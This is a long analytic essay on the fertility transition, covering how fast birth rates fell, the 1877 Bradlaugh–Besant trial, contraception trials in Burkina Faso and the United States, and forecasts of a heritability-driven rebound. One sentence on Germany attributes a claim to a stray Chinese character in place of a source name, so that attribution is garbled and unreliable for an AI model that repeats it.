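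Fernández-Villaverde and Guner do find a steady acceleration in a regression that weights countries by population. The slope is about 0.3 steeper for each century later that a decline starts, after allowing for income and the starting birth rate, neither of which has a clear effect. Falls beginning after 1960 were also about 0.15 a year steeper than those beginning between 1900 and 1960, but the earlier period includes both the slow falls before 1930 and the fast ones after it. The unweighted averages suggest one large speed-up around the middle of the twentieth century and little acceleration since.

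Bongaarts's figures are also evidence against a continuing acceleration. In the 2002 paper, fertility in developing countries with four to six births per woman fell more slowly after 1975 than it had in countries at the same level before then. Fertility tended to fall slowly at first in countries that began their transitions with low life expectancy and literacy, as later starters more often did. In the 2013 paper, fertility in sub-Saharan Africa was 26% below its peak ten years after the decline began and 37% below after twenty years, compared with 31% and 48% elsewhere in the developing world.

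This seems at odds with Ethiopia, which has the steepest slope of the four countries in the first table. Ethiopia may be an unusually fast country in a slow region. Counting in points also makes the decline look faster in countries that start high, whereas Bongaarts measures percentages. For the speed of a recent transition, 40 to 46 years is a better single reference figure than 10 years or Ethiopia's 29.

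### What the straight line hides

The fitted dates for the decline are 1884 to 1940 in Belgium and 1883 to 1995 in the Netherlands. It is hard to believe that the Dutch decline took twice as long, and the likely reason for the difference is the baby boom, the mid-century rise in births in many rich countries. Belgium's fitted decline ends before the boom, so the boom counts as variation around the low plateau. The Dutch fitted decline continues through the boom and ends after it.

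The same accident may explain part of the gap between Great Britain, whose line ends in 1939, and Denmark, whose line ends in 1983. For the United States, Delventhal and colleagues fit a single fall from 1803 to 1980, though births rose during two of those decades. A slope over such a long period is an average and may not match the rate of decline in any particular decade.

Age structure can also distort the slope, because crude birth rates depend on the share of women of childbearing age as well as on how many children they have. Suppose women have two children each, spread evenly over the 35 years from age 15 to 49. If these women make up 25% of the population, there are 1,000 × 0.25 × 2 ÷ 35 = 14.3 births per 1,000 people. If they make up 20%, there are 11.4, even though their behaviour is the same. A country that has just left high fertility has many young adults, which raises its crude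 rate for a while. The rate then drops further as the population ages.

Germany had 654,241 births in 2025, the fewest since the Second World War, although women were having slightly more children each than in the mid-1990s, when the total fertility rate fell as low as 1.24. 马 explains that the small generation born in those years has now reached childbearing age.

Bongaarts measured the decline with total fertility rates, which are free of this distortion, using United Nations estimates for 143 developing countries from 1950 to 2000. Fertility usually fell quickly in the first decade, and the decline slowed once fertility was below about four births per woman. Before 1975, fertility fell by 0.15 births per woman a year in countries with four to six births per woman, and by 0.04 a year in countries with 2.0 to 2.5. The decline also slowed over time in countries whose transitions began in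 the 1960s, from 0.15 a year in the early 1970s to 0.06 a year in the 1990s. By then, fertility in these countries ranged from 4.9 births per woman in Guatemala to 1.5 in South Korea.

Part of this slowing is arithmetic, because the same percentage fall removes fewer births when fertility is already low. Losing 0.15 births per woman a year is a 3% fall when the rate is five, and losing 0.04 is a 1.8% fall when the rate is 2.25. The decline therefore slowed by almost three-quarters when measured in births per woman, but by only about 40% when measured as a percentage of the rate.

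Bongaarts expected fertility in many countries to stall above replacement, for decades in some cases, or to approach it very slowly. Surveys from the 1990s supported this. Fertility fell only from 3.4 to 3.3 births per woman over seven years in Bangladesh, and from 2.8 to 2.6 over ten years in Colombia. But Colombia was at or below the replacement level of 2.1 by 2010, which suggests that a slow decade in the middle of a transition is weak evidence that the decline is ending.

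### Measuring the fall against life expectancy

If parents respond to falling mortality, it makes more sense to measure how far births drop for each year added to life expectancy than for each calendar year. Kenji Itao does this in *Two universal pathways in demographic transition*, with data from 237 countries and territories between 1800 and 2020.

Itao searched for the years at which to split the data and for the curve that best fitted each part. One split, near 1950, improved the fit a great deal, and further splits added little. Before it, the points cluster around

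birth rate × life expectancy = 1,300,

which is the first phase described earlier, in which fewer births roughly offset longer lives. After it, they cluster around

birth rate × e^(life expectancy ÷ 17) = 1,316.

On the second curve, each extra year of life expectancy goes with a birth rate about 6% lower. When life expectancy rises from 60 to 70, births per 1,000 fall from 21.7 to 18.6 (14%) on the first curve and from 38.6 to 21.4 (45%) on the second. Life expectancy rose at a similar pace in both phases, so the difference comes from how much births fell for each year of life expectancy gained.

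Sweden and Italy moved down the first curve and switched to the second where the two meet, at a life expectancy of around 70. Iran and Kenya followed the second from the start of their decline. Myanmar moved down the first about a century after Western countries had. The two curves, together with a flat line for countries where the decline had not begun, account for 89% of the variation in birth rates. They do almost as well on countries that Itao left out when fitting the curves.

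Itao also checked whether ageing populations could produce the pattern. The two phases remained when births were divided by the number of people aged 15 to 60, and when the total fertility rate was used instead. Moving the split to 1930 made little difference, though 1910 and 1970 worked less well. The slopes also show a speed-up among fertility declines that began after 1930, so two methods with different assumptions point to one change of regime between 1930 and 1950.

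The curves do not show that longer lives caused the fall in births, because incomes and the education spending that Itao uses to explain the second phase also rose over the same years. Calculating a speed in years from the curves also requires a forecast of life expectancy.

### Is the low plateau real?

A plateau at the bottom of the fertility decline would matter a great deal to a forecaster, because it would mean that the divergence between proxy and target has a natural limit. The dates fitted by Delventhal and colleagues seem to show one, with the birth rate levelling off in 1981 in Singapore, 1993 in Japan and 1996 in South Korea.

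Births have since fallen further in Singapore, Japan and South Korea. Singapore had 29,864 births in 2025, down 11.4% in one year, according to Tan (2026), *Singapore births fall to lowest since independence*. Japan's total fertility rate fell for the tenth year in a row, to 1.14, and its 671,236 births were the fewest since records began in 1899, according to Xinhua's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*. South Korea's fertility rate reached its low of 0.72 27 years after its supposed plateau began.

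The plateau is partly an assumption of the method. One rule of thumb gives a country an end date whenever its fitted birth rate finishes below 12, even if the statistical test found no levelling off. The data also stopped in 2016, so the fit was unlikely to detect a renewed fall. An end date assigned this way is better read as the end of the steep part of the decline.

Fertility has also fallen recently outside East Asia. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner looked at countries that had 2.1 births per woman or fewer in 2010, and most of them had a lower rate in 2023. Finland went from 1.863 to 1.280, Sweden from 1.973 to 1.430 and Chile from 1.844 to 1.167. These three rates fell by 0.04 to 0.05 births per woman a year, about the pace Bongaarts measured just above replacement. That is 2.4% to 3.5% a year, about as fast as fertility fell before 1975 in countries with five births per woman. These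 are among the larger declines, and France's rate fell less, from 2.017 to 1.639. More than two-thirds of people now live in countries with fertility below replacement, according to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*.

Itao's second curve also has no lower limit, and birth rates in some countries have fallen below the curve. At a life expectancy of 85, it gives 8.9 births per 1,000 people. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner calculate that Japan's population would eventually shrink by 48.8% if yearly births stayed at their current number and everyone lived to 85. That implies a current birth rate of about 6.0 per 1,000. Japan's large elderly population explains part of the gap.

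Germany's fertility looks more like a plateau. Its fitted fall ended in 1975, and in 2025 its total fertility rate was still slightly above its 1990s low. But the rate has fallen every year since 2022, and Statistisches Bundesamt's *Zusammengefasste Geburtenziffer sinkt im Jahr 2025 auf 1,32 Kinder je Frau* gives the 2025 rate as the lowest since 1997.

Some of the recent decline may be delay. When women have children later, births move into later years and the total fertility rate drops, even if every woman ends up with as many children as before. Bongaarts warns that this can distort any analysis of fertility trends. The average age of German mothers is rising by about 0.1 years each year, so roughly a tenth of births are being postponed. Without the delay, a rate of 1.32 would be about 1.32 ÷ 0.9 = 1.47. This correction is rough because it ignores birth order, but it suggests that postponement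 explains only a small part of the gap to 2.1.

South Korea is now the main exception to the continuing fall. Births there rose 14.3% in the first nine months of 2026, the fastest growth for that period since records began in 1981, and the fertility rate reached 0.90 in the third quarter (The Korea Times, *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record*, 2026). The statistics ministry credits more marriages, more people in their thirties and warmer attitudes to having children. The number of people in their thirties cannot explain much of the latest rise, because the fertility rate does not depend on how many women there are, and it rose nearly as much as births did. In September, births were up 12.2% on the year and the fertility rate had gone from 0.85 to 0.95 (Xinhua, *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September*, 2026).

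So a country's fertility rate can rise quite fast from a record low. Even at 0.95, though, each generation would be less than half the size of the one before. It is harder to say whether the rise will last. Marriages, which tend to lead births in South Korea, were 11.7% lower in September 2026 than a year earlier, but the Chuseok holiday may account for some of the drop because it was in September in 2026 and in October in 2025.

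## Separating new means of birth control from new reasons to use them

A slope fitted to birth rates shows how fast people changed their behaviour, but not whether they had gained new means of limiting births or new reasons to do so. In 1973 the demographer Ansley Coale proposed that three conditions must hold before couples have fewer children (summarised in Beach and Hanlon, 2021, *Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition*). Couples must see family size as something they can choose, they must gain from keeping it small, and they must know a way to prevent births and be able to use it.

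Because all three conditions are necessary, the last one to be met determines when fertility falls. Free pills will make no difference to a woman who wants eight children, but they may matter a great deal to one who wants two. So a finding that contraception had no effect on births may only mean that another of the conditions was missing in that place.

The available means of birth control are part of people's options, and the gains from using them depend on people's circumstances. Seeing family size as a choice is harder to classify because it depends on norms, and a change in norms may or may not change what people want.

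### When the means arrived and when births fell

The timing of the main birth control methods does not match the falls in births well. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner fitted the later start dates used here, except for the English date of 1877, which is from Beach and Hanlon.

| Date | New means | Start of a lasting fall in births |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient | Withdrawal, abstinence | |
| Well before 1800 | Late marriage in western Europe | |
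| 1820s or earlier | | France |
| 1840s–1850s | Rubber condoms | |
| 1877 or 1884 | | England |
| 1886 | | Denmark |
| 1956 | | Brazil |
| 1957 | The pill, in the United States | |
| 1959 | | Turkey |
| 1990–1994 | | Liberia, Ethiopia |

The French began to have smaller families before rubber condoms existed. Beach and Hanlon put the French fall in fertility roughly half a century before the British one, which would mean the 1820s. Many historians trace it to the late eighteenth century. Either way, French couples must have relied on old methods such as withdrawal, which couples all over Europe could also use.

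French-speaking Canadians had the same language and ancestry as the French, but their fertility did not fall early. Beach and Hanlon speculate that this is because Canada left French rule before the Revolution and kept a strong Catholic Church. They also cite work by Guillaume Blanc suggesting that the Church's waning influence helped to bring about France's early decline. If so, the change in France was that couples came to think they were allowed to choose. But the two populations differed in many other ways, such as how easily they could get land, which was much easier in Canada, so this contrast is only suggestive.

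In Ethiopia, by contrast, births began to fall 37 years after the pill went on sale in the United States. Some of that delay must be due to the time it took for the pill to reach women in rural Ethiopia. But births in Brazil began to fall a year before the pill went on sale at all, so the date of an invention is a poor guide to when people will change their behaviour.

### The English break of 1877

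The birth rate in England and Wales began to fall sharply in 1877, in every region and in both town and country. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner date the start to 1884, but their fitted line is poorly suited to dating a sudden change. Wages and the value of schooling change gradually, and at different times in London and in rural Wales, so it is hard to see how they could have caused a sudden fall everywhere in the same year.

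Beach and Hanlon looked for the same change in the fertility trend among people of British descent abroad. Their neighbours from other backgrounds faced much the same wages, prices and laws, so if only the British group's fertility changed after 1877, the cause probably spread through ties to Britain.

| Comparison | Extra fall in births per 1,000 women a year |
|---|---|
| Canada: all-British county against all-French county | 16–18 |
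| Canada: British-origin women against others in the same county | 5.2 |
| United States: married daughters of British immigrants against those of other Europeans | 2.5–3.1 |

Canada had no birth register, so Beach and Hanlon counted the children in the censuses of 1871, 1881 and 1891 and worked back to their years of birth. The extra fall in an all-British county was 12–13% of the birth rate. They found no clear difference in trend between the two kinds of county before 1877, and the gap was still there in the early 1880s.

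The comparison within counties also adjusts for each woman's age and the occupation of the head of her household. It gives a smaller figure, about 4% of the birth rate, partly because it leaves out children who lived apart from their mothers. French-speaking women may also have copied their British neighbours, which would shrink the difference. In South Africa's Cape Colony, Beach and Hanlon found a similar fall in districts where more of the white population was British, though the data there are thinner and the result depends somewhat on how they weight the districts.

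They think the trigger was the trial of Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant, two campaigners for free thought who had republished a book on birth control by an American doctor, Charles Knowlton. The pair told the police where and when they would sell it, to test the censorship laws. The central question in the main trial, which lasted five days in June 1877, was whether it was moral for married couples to choose the size of their family. The jury convicted them, but they won on appeal in 1878 on a technicality.

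Knowlton's book had been on sale in England since 1834, but few people had bought it. In 1877 the newspapers in one digital archive printed almost 1,200 articles that named Bradlaugh or Besant, up from almost none in earlier years. English-language papers in Canada also covered their trial. Beach and Hanlon found no report of it in Quebec's French-language papers, though these did write about Bradlaugh in the 1880s.

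Beach and Hanlon used the opening dates of local newspapers to test whether the news itself affected births. They compared 98 districts outside London. In some, a new paper opened between 1875 and 1877, in time to report on the trial, and in the others one opened between 1878 and 1880. Whether a paper opened just before or just after the trial was largely luck, so the two groups of districts should otherwise be similar. Over the next five years, births fell by an extra 2.7 per 1,000 women for each paper that had opened in time. When they tried other dividing years between 1872 and 1882, they found an effect only for 1877 and 1878.

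An extra 2.7 births per 1,000 women is only around 2% of the birth rate at the time. But people in every district could hear about the trial in other ways, so the comparison measures the effect of hearing more about it. Beach and Hanlon conclude that the trial's full effect was large enough to explain the sharp bend. The newspaper test is consistent with that conclusion but cannot establish it, because every district had some exposure to the trial.

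The trial introduced no new device. Newspapers argued about morality and never described methods. The pamphlets that sold in huge numbers afterwards did describe them, but they recommended withdrawal, sponges and douching, and Besant's gave wrong advice about the safe days of the month. Some couples probably learned of a method they had not known, and Beach and Hanlon accept that this knowledge, as well as new attitudes, may have spread through ties to Britain. They believe that the economic reasons for smaller families already existed and that Victorian morality had been holding couples back.

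It isn't obvious whether to call this value drift, and we can't tell from birth records whether people's wishes changed or they just became willing to act on them. Suppose a couple in 1876 wanted no more children but also wanted to avoid doing wrong. The trial might have persuaded them that contraception was not wrong, which would have let them act on an old wish while hardly changing what they wanted. Or it might have given them a new wish by persuading them that a small family was a mark of responsibility.

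Beach and Hanlon admit that some other event might soon have had the same effect, but they point out that Germany's transition came only after 1900, decades after Britain's. Neighbouring societies with similar economic development can keep quite different norms for a long time.

### Free contraception in Burkina Faso

In *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility*, Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with 14,545 households in rural Burkina Faso that changed the price of contraception and little else. They found that three years of free contraception did not lower births.

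The earlier working paper by Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues (2024) describes a study of 100 public health centres and five villages around each. For half of the centres, women living nearby received vouchers that covered the full cost of contraception. For the other half, the vouchers gave 10% off. The women were married, aged 17 to 35, and neither pregnant nor caring for a very young baby when they joined. A contraceptive implant cost about $5 to insert and $4 to remove, in a region where half the people live on $250 a year or less.

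In this table, the last column adds the estimated effect of free contraception to the average for the comparison group.

| Over three years | 10% discount | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Women who gave birth | 62.3% | 60.6% |
| Women who used modern contraception | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Months of use | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| Women who redeemed a voucher | 14.2% | 17.4% |

The difference in births could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 4.1 percentage points to a rise of 0.7. Even a fall of 4.1 points in every three-year period would mean only about 0.41 fewer children per woman over thirty years of childbearing (10 × 0.041). Most women who redeemed the free vouchers had already been using contraception.

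When the trial began, 92% of the women wanted another child. On average they wanted six children in total, while the men wanted nine. Most of the women also had a practical reason to want children, as 81% said they could not cope in old age without their children's support.

Making contraception free did not significantly reduce births among the roughly 41% of women who had said they could not afford it, or among the 38% with an unmet need for it. These answers had suggested a large demand for contraception, but for women with an unmet need, the estimated fall in births was only 1.1 points. The usual measure of unmet need evidently counts many women who would not use contraception even if it were free.

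Distance may matter more than price. Among women who lived within two kilometres of a health centre, free vouchers raised the use of contraception by 6.4 percentage points and lowered the share giving birth by 3.2 percentage points. Neither result is reliable, because Dupas and colleagues tested many subgroups, and the increase in use is not statistically significant after correcting for this.

The researchers also tried to give people new reasons to use contraception. In some villages they held public debates on family size or showed a film of such debates, and they told some households how far child mortality had fallen. None of this affected births, whether or not contraception was free. On average, the women thought that about 20 of every 100 children die before the age of five, but the true figure was about 10. According to J-PAL's *The Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility in Burkina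 Faso*, about half of participants thought their children faced the same risk as the previous generation had. The information did not change these beliefs, so the trial could not test whether parents would have fewer children if they knew how many now survive.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The women already knew about contraception and could buy it, and 31% were using a modern method at the start. Many were also still some way short of the number of children they wanted. The trial shows that removing a modest price has little effect in those conditions, but it cannot show what would have happened if contraception had previously been unavailable.

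A different experiment in the same country did reduce births. In *The Media or the Message*, Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen (2021) randomly assigned half of 16 local radio stations to run a family planning campaign for two and a half years. The stations aired short spots ten times a day and discussion programmes that listeners could phone in to. In the campaign areas, the share of women using modern contraception rose by 5.9 percentage points from a base of 29.5%, and women aged 29 to 49 were 10% less likely to have given birth in the final year.

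The campaign corrected mistaken beliefs. Women in campaign areas were 9 percentage points less likely to say that modern contraception can make a woman sterile. They did not want fewer children than other women, and the campaign worked best on women who already wanted to delay or stop having children. So births fell without any detectable value drift. With only 16 stations, the estimates are imprecise, and the rise in contraceptive use is barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.046).

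Fear of contraception and differences between the two groups of women can help reconcile the experiments. A woman who thinks an implant will leave her infertile does not really have the means to space her children, however cheap the implant is. The women whose births fell were also older than most of those in the voucher trial, and more likely to have all the children they wanted. But fear cannot be the whole explanation, because free vouchers had no clear effect even among women who did not think contraception harmful.

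### Where access changed births

A model by the economists Robert Michael and Robert Willis shows how wants and means combine. Bailey (2009), in *Momma's Got the Pill*, uses it to study the United States. Each method of birth control has a fixed cost, such as finding a doctor and learning to use it, and a further cost for every birth it prevents:

total cost = fixed cost + (cost per birth prevented × births prevented).

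Couples choose the least burdensome method for the number of births they want to prevent. Suppose withdrawal has no initial burden and a burden of 3 units per birth prevented, while the pill has an initial burden of 4 units and adds 1 per birth prevented. A couple who would otherwise have eight children and want six must prevent two births, and the burden is 6 units with either method. If they want only two, they must prevent six births, and the burden is 18 units with withdrawal and 10 with the pill. The pill is therefore a large improvement for couples who want small families but makes little difference to those who want large ones.

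Americans in the 1950s and 1960s were mostly like the couple who wanted fewer children. Bailey measured the pill's effect using old state laws. Most states had passed "Comstock laws" against obscenity in the late nineteenth century. By an accident of wording, 24 of them banned the sale of contraceptives and others did not. These bans had little effect on older methods, but they made the pill harder to get after it came out in 1957. States began to change their laws after the Supreme Court struck down Connecticut's ban on using contraceptives in *Griswold v. Connecticut* in 1965.

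In 1965, married women in states with sales bans were 25–30% less likely to have used the pill than women in other states in the same region. By 1970 the difference had almost disappeared. Bailey found no similar pattern for other contraceptives, which makes it less likely that women in these states simply wanted more children.

Bailey worked out in advance how much this should matter. About 65.7% of married women could conceive and were not trying to. The bans kept about 7% of these women off the pill, and without it about 17.7% of them would become pregnant in a year:

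0.657 × 0.07 × 0.177 ≈ 0.008 births per married woman per year.

That is 8 extra births per 1,000 married women, or about 6 per 1,000 women overall, since roughly 70% were married. The gap in births between the two groups of states grew by 7 to 9 per 1,000 women between 1957 and 1965, a little more than the calculation predicts, and then shrank by about 4. A cheaper method can reduce accidental births, but it also leads more couples to try to prevent births.

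The gap did not close completely, so either the bans had lasting effects or those states differed in some other way. Still, the timing of the gap's rise and fall fits well with the pill as a cause. IWPR's *The Economic Effects of Contraceptive Access*, a review limited to studies that separate contraception from other changes of the period, likewise reports that legal access to the pill and affordable family planning both reduced births in the United States.

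Researchers have disagreed about how much of the whole American decline was due to the pill. In 1975 the demographer Charles Westoff attributed the entire fall in births within marriage during the 1960s to better control of fertility. The economist Gary Becker replied that births had fallen almost as fast in the 1920s, before the pill existed. Bailey, Guldi and Hershbein (2013), in *Is There A Case for a "Second Demographic Transition"?*, compared the two periods and largely agreed with Becker on this point. They found that the falls were similar in size and that the women affected in both periods ended up with the same average number of children.

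The spread around that average did change after 1960, as more women had exactly two children and fewer had none. Reliable contraception could produce this pattern, because couples no longer need to stop having children early for fear of an unplanned birth, and fewer have an unplanned birth after they meant to stop. So the pill helped people reach a target of about two children, but earlier Americans had reached a similar average without it.

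Other programmes in poorer countries have had larger effects than free vouchers did in Burkina Faso. Dupas and colleagues report that the best known, in Matlab in rural Bangladesh, lowered lifetime fertility by 14–23%. That is 0.8 to 1.4 fewer children for a woman who would otherwise have had six. A programme in Navrongo, Ghana, reduced fertility by 15%. In a trial in Malawi, the birth rate over two years was 5% with the programme and 9% without it.

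Critics have found flaws in the methods of the Matlab and Navrongo studies. The Malawi trial covered only women who had recently given birth, so its results may reflect longer gaps between births rather than fewer births overall. All three programmes also combined contraceptives with education and counselling, which may have changed what people wanted or removed fears like those in Burkina Faso. An Ethiopian study that only supplied contraceptives on credit found no significant effect on births after three years.

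Romania's government banned most abortions in October 1966, taking away what had been the country's main way of limiting births. The total fertility rate nearly doubled, from about 1.9 in 1966 to about 3.7 in 1967. It then gradually fell, returning to near 2 by the early 1980s with the ban still in force, as couples turned to illegal abortion and to old methods such as withdrawal. The ban raised births quickly but did not give people a lasting wish for larger families.

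The economist Lant Pritchett argued in 1994 that reducing fertility depends mainly on reducing the number of children people want. The return of low fertility in Romania and the voucher trial in Burkina Faso support this. Bailey objects that the burden of preventing births affects how many children people choose to have, just as the number they want affects which method they choose. In the example with withdrawal and the pill, a couple might settle for four children if preventing two more births carried a burden of 6 units, but stop at two if the burden were only 2. Surveys of desired family size are also flawed because a mother of six may not like to say that she wanted four.

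Differences in how many children people want seem to explain most of the gap between a country with six children per woman and one with two, as Pritchett argues. But where many people already want to stop having children, contraception can still change births by 10% or 20% and can make fertility fall some years earlier.

### How the fall spread between countries

If wants and norms matter so much, they may spread between countries. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner tested this by estimating the chance that a country's births begin to fall in a given year, if they have not already. They first predicted this chance from income per person alone, then added the number of countries where births had already begun to fall.

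They judge each version by its pseudo-R², which compares its log-likelihood, a measure of how well it fits the data, with that of a model that gives every country the same chance in every year:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the model ÷ log-likelihood of the constant-chance model).

A value of 0 means the model fits no better than one that uses the same chance for every case, and higher values mean a better fit. Unlike an ordinary R², the value is not the share of variation explained.

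| What the model includes | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Income per person | 0.079 |
| Income and earlier transitions anywhere | 0.360 |
| Income and earlier transitions, by closeness | 0.397 |
| Income, and closeness to Great Britain | 0.412 |

Income alone does poorly at explaining the fall in births, which fits the range of incomes at which the fall began. Countries did not have to reach a threshold of wealth first. For transitions that began between 1960 and 1990, the standard deviation of income per person was 1.64 times the average, compared with at most 0.48 times in earlier periods. Transitions after 1990 began at a typical income of $1,371, about half the level of the previous two groups.

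The start of a country's fertility transition is strongly associated with earlier transitions in places that are both nearby and similar in language. The association almost disappears when places are only nearby or only similar in language. We would expect this if people learn about small families by talking to each other and reading the same things.

However, these figures are weak evidence of causation. The jump from 0.079 to 0.360 is the least convincing, because the number of countries that have started can only go up. Anything else that increased worldwide over the same period, such as child survival, schooling or foreign aid for family planning, would improve the fit in much the same way. The versions that account for closeness are better because they compare countries in the same year. But neighbours with a common language often also share a religion, trade and colonial history, and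 may change together without copying each other.

Income is the only domestic explanation in the table, so the estimates do not show that spread matters more than education or mortality. They also do not show what spreads, because clinics and contraceptives cross borders along with ideas. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner acknowledge that their income figures do not identify the mechanisms. The Canadian comparison is stronger evidence that norms or knowledge can spread, because the two groups of women lived in the same counties and had access to the same shops.

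### Which condition set the date and the speed

Before 1877, couples in England had reasons to want fewer children and knew some ways to avoid having them, but they probably lacked permission. Births began to fall within a year or so of a public argument about whether couples were allowed to limit them. But the trial can explain only the start of the fall. The extra effect of newspapers was already fading ten years later, while the fall continued until the late 1930s. Its speed over those decades must have depended more on changes in couples' reasons for wanting fewer children, such as the rising value of schooling.

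In the United States after 1957, births fell sooner where women could easily buy the pill, so for a time better birth control determined how quickly births fell. The level they fell to depended on how many children people wanted. That number had been about the same for women who came of age in the 1920s and 1930s.

In rural Burkina Faso, most couples still gain from having many children, or believe that they do, so cheaper contraception cannot speed up the fall in fertility much. Better information can speed it up among the minority who want to stop having children but fear the available methods.

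Better contraceptives do not seem to explain much of the difference in speed between periods either. Couples in countries where the fall began after 1990 could in principle use implants and injections that nobody had in 1960, yet births there have fallen no faster than in countries that started between 1930 and 1990. The pill may have contributed to the earlier speed-up, since countries that began between 1930 and 1960 had it for much of their decline. But the best-fitting date for the change that Itao found in the relation between births and life expectancy is near 1950, before the pill was on sale.

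A forecaster can learn little from the date a new option appears alone, and more from how many people already want what it makes possible. If many do, as in the United States in 1960, behaviour can change within a few years, but an option few people want can go largely unused even when it is free and familiar. England before 1877 is the hardest case to predict, because people there seem to have had both a motive and a method for years without any sign of it in birth records.

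## Checking whether natural selection reverses the decline

Some people still have large families in countries where contraception is cheap and familiar. If they pass on the inclination to do so, each generation will contain more people like them, and births should eventually rise. Selection would then favour drives that lead to many descendants under the new conditions.

### The breeder's equation

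Animal breeders predict the effect of one generation of selection with a short formula:

response = heritability × selection differential

The response is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. The selection differential is the parents' average, counting each parent once for every child, minus the average of their whole generation. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation, within one population at one time, that comes from genetic differences.

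For family size, the selection differential equals the variance divided by the mean. Suppose three women have zero, two and four children, an average of two. Two of the six children have a mother with two children, and four have a mother with four, so the average family size of the mothers, counted once per child, is (2 × 2 + 4 × 4) ÷ 6 = 3.33. The selection differential is the difference between the two averages, 1.33, which equals the variance (2.67) divided by the mean (2).

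If family size in a population has a mean of 2, a variance of 2 and a heritability of 0.2, the selection differential is 2 ÷ 2 = 1 child. The response is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the next generation would average 2.2 children.

This answer holds only if prices, norms, schooling and contraception stay much the same for the next generation, so that the same genes lead to the same number of children. People from large families must also be as likely as others to survive and have children, which the Swedish records suggest they are. For the rise to repeat in later generations, the heritability and the selection differential must stay the same too.

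### How strongly family size runs in families

In pre-industrial England, the number of children a woman had was almost unrelated to the number her mother had. Murphy (2013), in *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, cites a study of 10,931 mother–daughter pairs that found a correlation of only 0.02. In recent surveys from 28 countries, Murphy found correlations mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, with a median of 0.14. Across Europe and North America, regional averages ranged from 0.09 in North America to 0.19 in eastern Europe. In Chile, the correlation was about zero. The link was about as strong for sons as for daughters. Each extra sibling was associated with having about 4% more children, or 3% after allowing for education and, in some surveys, religious attendance.

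New options may explain why the link grew. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, by Collins and Page, points out that selection tends to use up genetic variation in traits closely tied to fitness. Family size should therefore once have had little heritability. When people could choose how many children to have, differences in how much they wanted children, or how carefully they planned, began to affect family size. So the changes that lowered births may also have given selection heritable variation to act on.

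The link can also weaken or reverse. Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, studied 40 developing countries and found that it broke down when births began to fall. In many of the earlier cohorts, women with more siblings had fewer children. Vogl's explanation is that better-off parents had once had the largest families, and their well-educated children were then among the first to have small ones. The link became positive later in the transition. In France it has since weakened, and among women born in the 1960s it was only half as strong as among those born in the late 1920s, according to *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*

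### Telling genes and upbringing apart

Parents pass on religion, education and ideas about family life as well as genes. Mills and Tropf (2015), in *The Biodemography of Fertility*, review ways to separate genetic influences from the others. The crudest method doubles the correlation between parents' and children's fertility, because a parent and child share half their genes on average. This overestimates the genetic influence if upbringing also makes them alike.

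Twin studies do better. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, but both kinds grow up together, so

heritability ≈ 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins).

If the correlations were 0.35 for identical twins and 0.20 for fraternal twins, heritability would be about 0.30. This assumes that parents and others treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal ones. Twin studies also leave out only children, so they miss the smallest families.

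*Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (Tropf, Stulp and colleagues, 2015) used a newer method, which compares the DNA of unrelated people. The study tested whether British and Dutch women who were slightly more alike genetically also had more similar numbers of children. The method counts only common genetic variants, so it probably underestimates how much genes influence the number of children women have.

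| Evidence | Heritability of number of children |
|---|---|
| British aristocrats, parent–child correlation doubled | 0.40 |
| Danish twins, before the transition | near 0 |
| Danish twins, during the transition | up to 0.4–0.5 |
| Danish twins, 1950s | just over 0.25 |
| American relatives | 0.33 |
| British and Dutch women, DNA | 0.10 (standard error 0.05) |

Collins and Page take 0.2 to 0.4 as the usual range for modern populations. The DNA result suggests that a forecaster should also try 0.1.

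### The forecast of a rebound

In 2019, the United Nations assumed that fertility in countries past the demographic transition would fluctuate around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced that assumption with the breeder's equation in their forecast, published that year, using a heritability of 0.3 and spreading each generation's response to selection over six five-year steps.

They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The selection differential is then exactly one child at any level of fertility. So the model adds 0.3 ÷ 6 = 0.05 births per woman every five years, or 0.3 per generation, and never stops. These are its median projections for 2095–2100:

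| | Births per woman, UN method | Births per woman, with heritability |
|---|---|---|
| World | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |

World population would reach 12.4 billion in 2100, instead of 11.3 billion, and would still be growing.

The Poisson assumption overstates how strongly selection raises fertility. In Tropf and colleagues' sample, British women averaged 2.07 children with a standard deviation of 1.21, which gives a selection differential of 1.21² ÷ 2.07 = 0.71. The Dutch differential is 0.64. With a differential of about 0.7, selection adds 0.21 children per generation if heritability is 0.3, but only 0.07 if it is 0.1.

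Vogl measured the upward pressure on fertility more directly, by comparing average fertility with what it would have been if every woman's parents had had the same number of children. In populations with fewer than three births per woman, the difference was about 4%, or 0.08 children per woman where the average is two. That difference includes the effects of upbringing as well as genes.

The other problem is that the model doesn't allow for new influences that lower births. Applied to Sweden from 2010 to 2023, it would add about 0.13 births per woman, whereas the actual rate fell by 0.54. World fertility in the model starts to rise around 2060, according to *How Long Will Population Fall?*, and ends the century at 2.21, but actual world fertility is already about that low. Collins and Page acknowledge that cultural or environmental changes could delay the rise.

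### Why a high-fertility group may not take over

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, reply that a group with large families can shrink if too many of its children leave. Suppose women in the group have F daughters on average, and a share p of these daughters go on to have large families themselves. If nobody joins from outside, each generation of the group is p × F times the size of the last, so the group shrinks when

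p × F < 1.

In their worked example, high-fertility women have an average of 1.2 daughters, 80% of whom also have large families. Other women have an average of 0.33 daughters, and a quarter of those daughters switch to large families. Daughters would clearly resemble their mothers in family size, but the population would still shrink by about 1.3% a generation.

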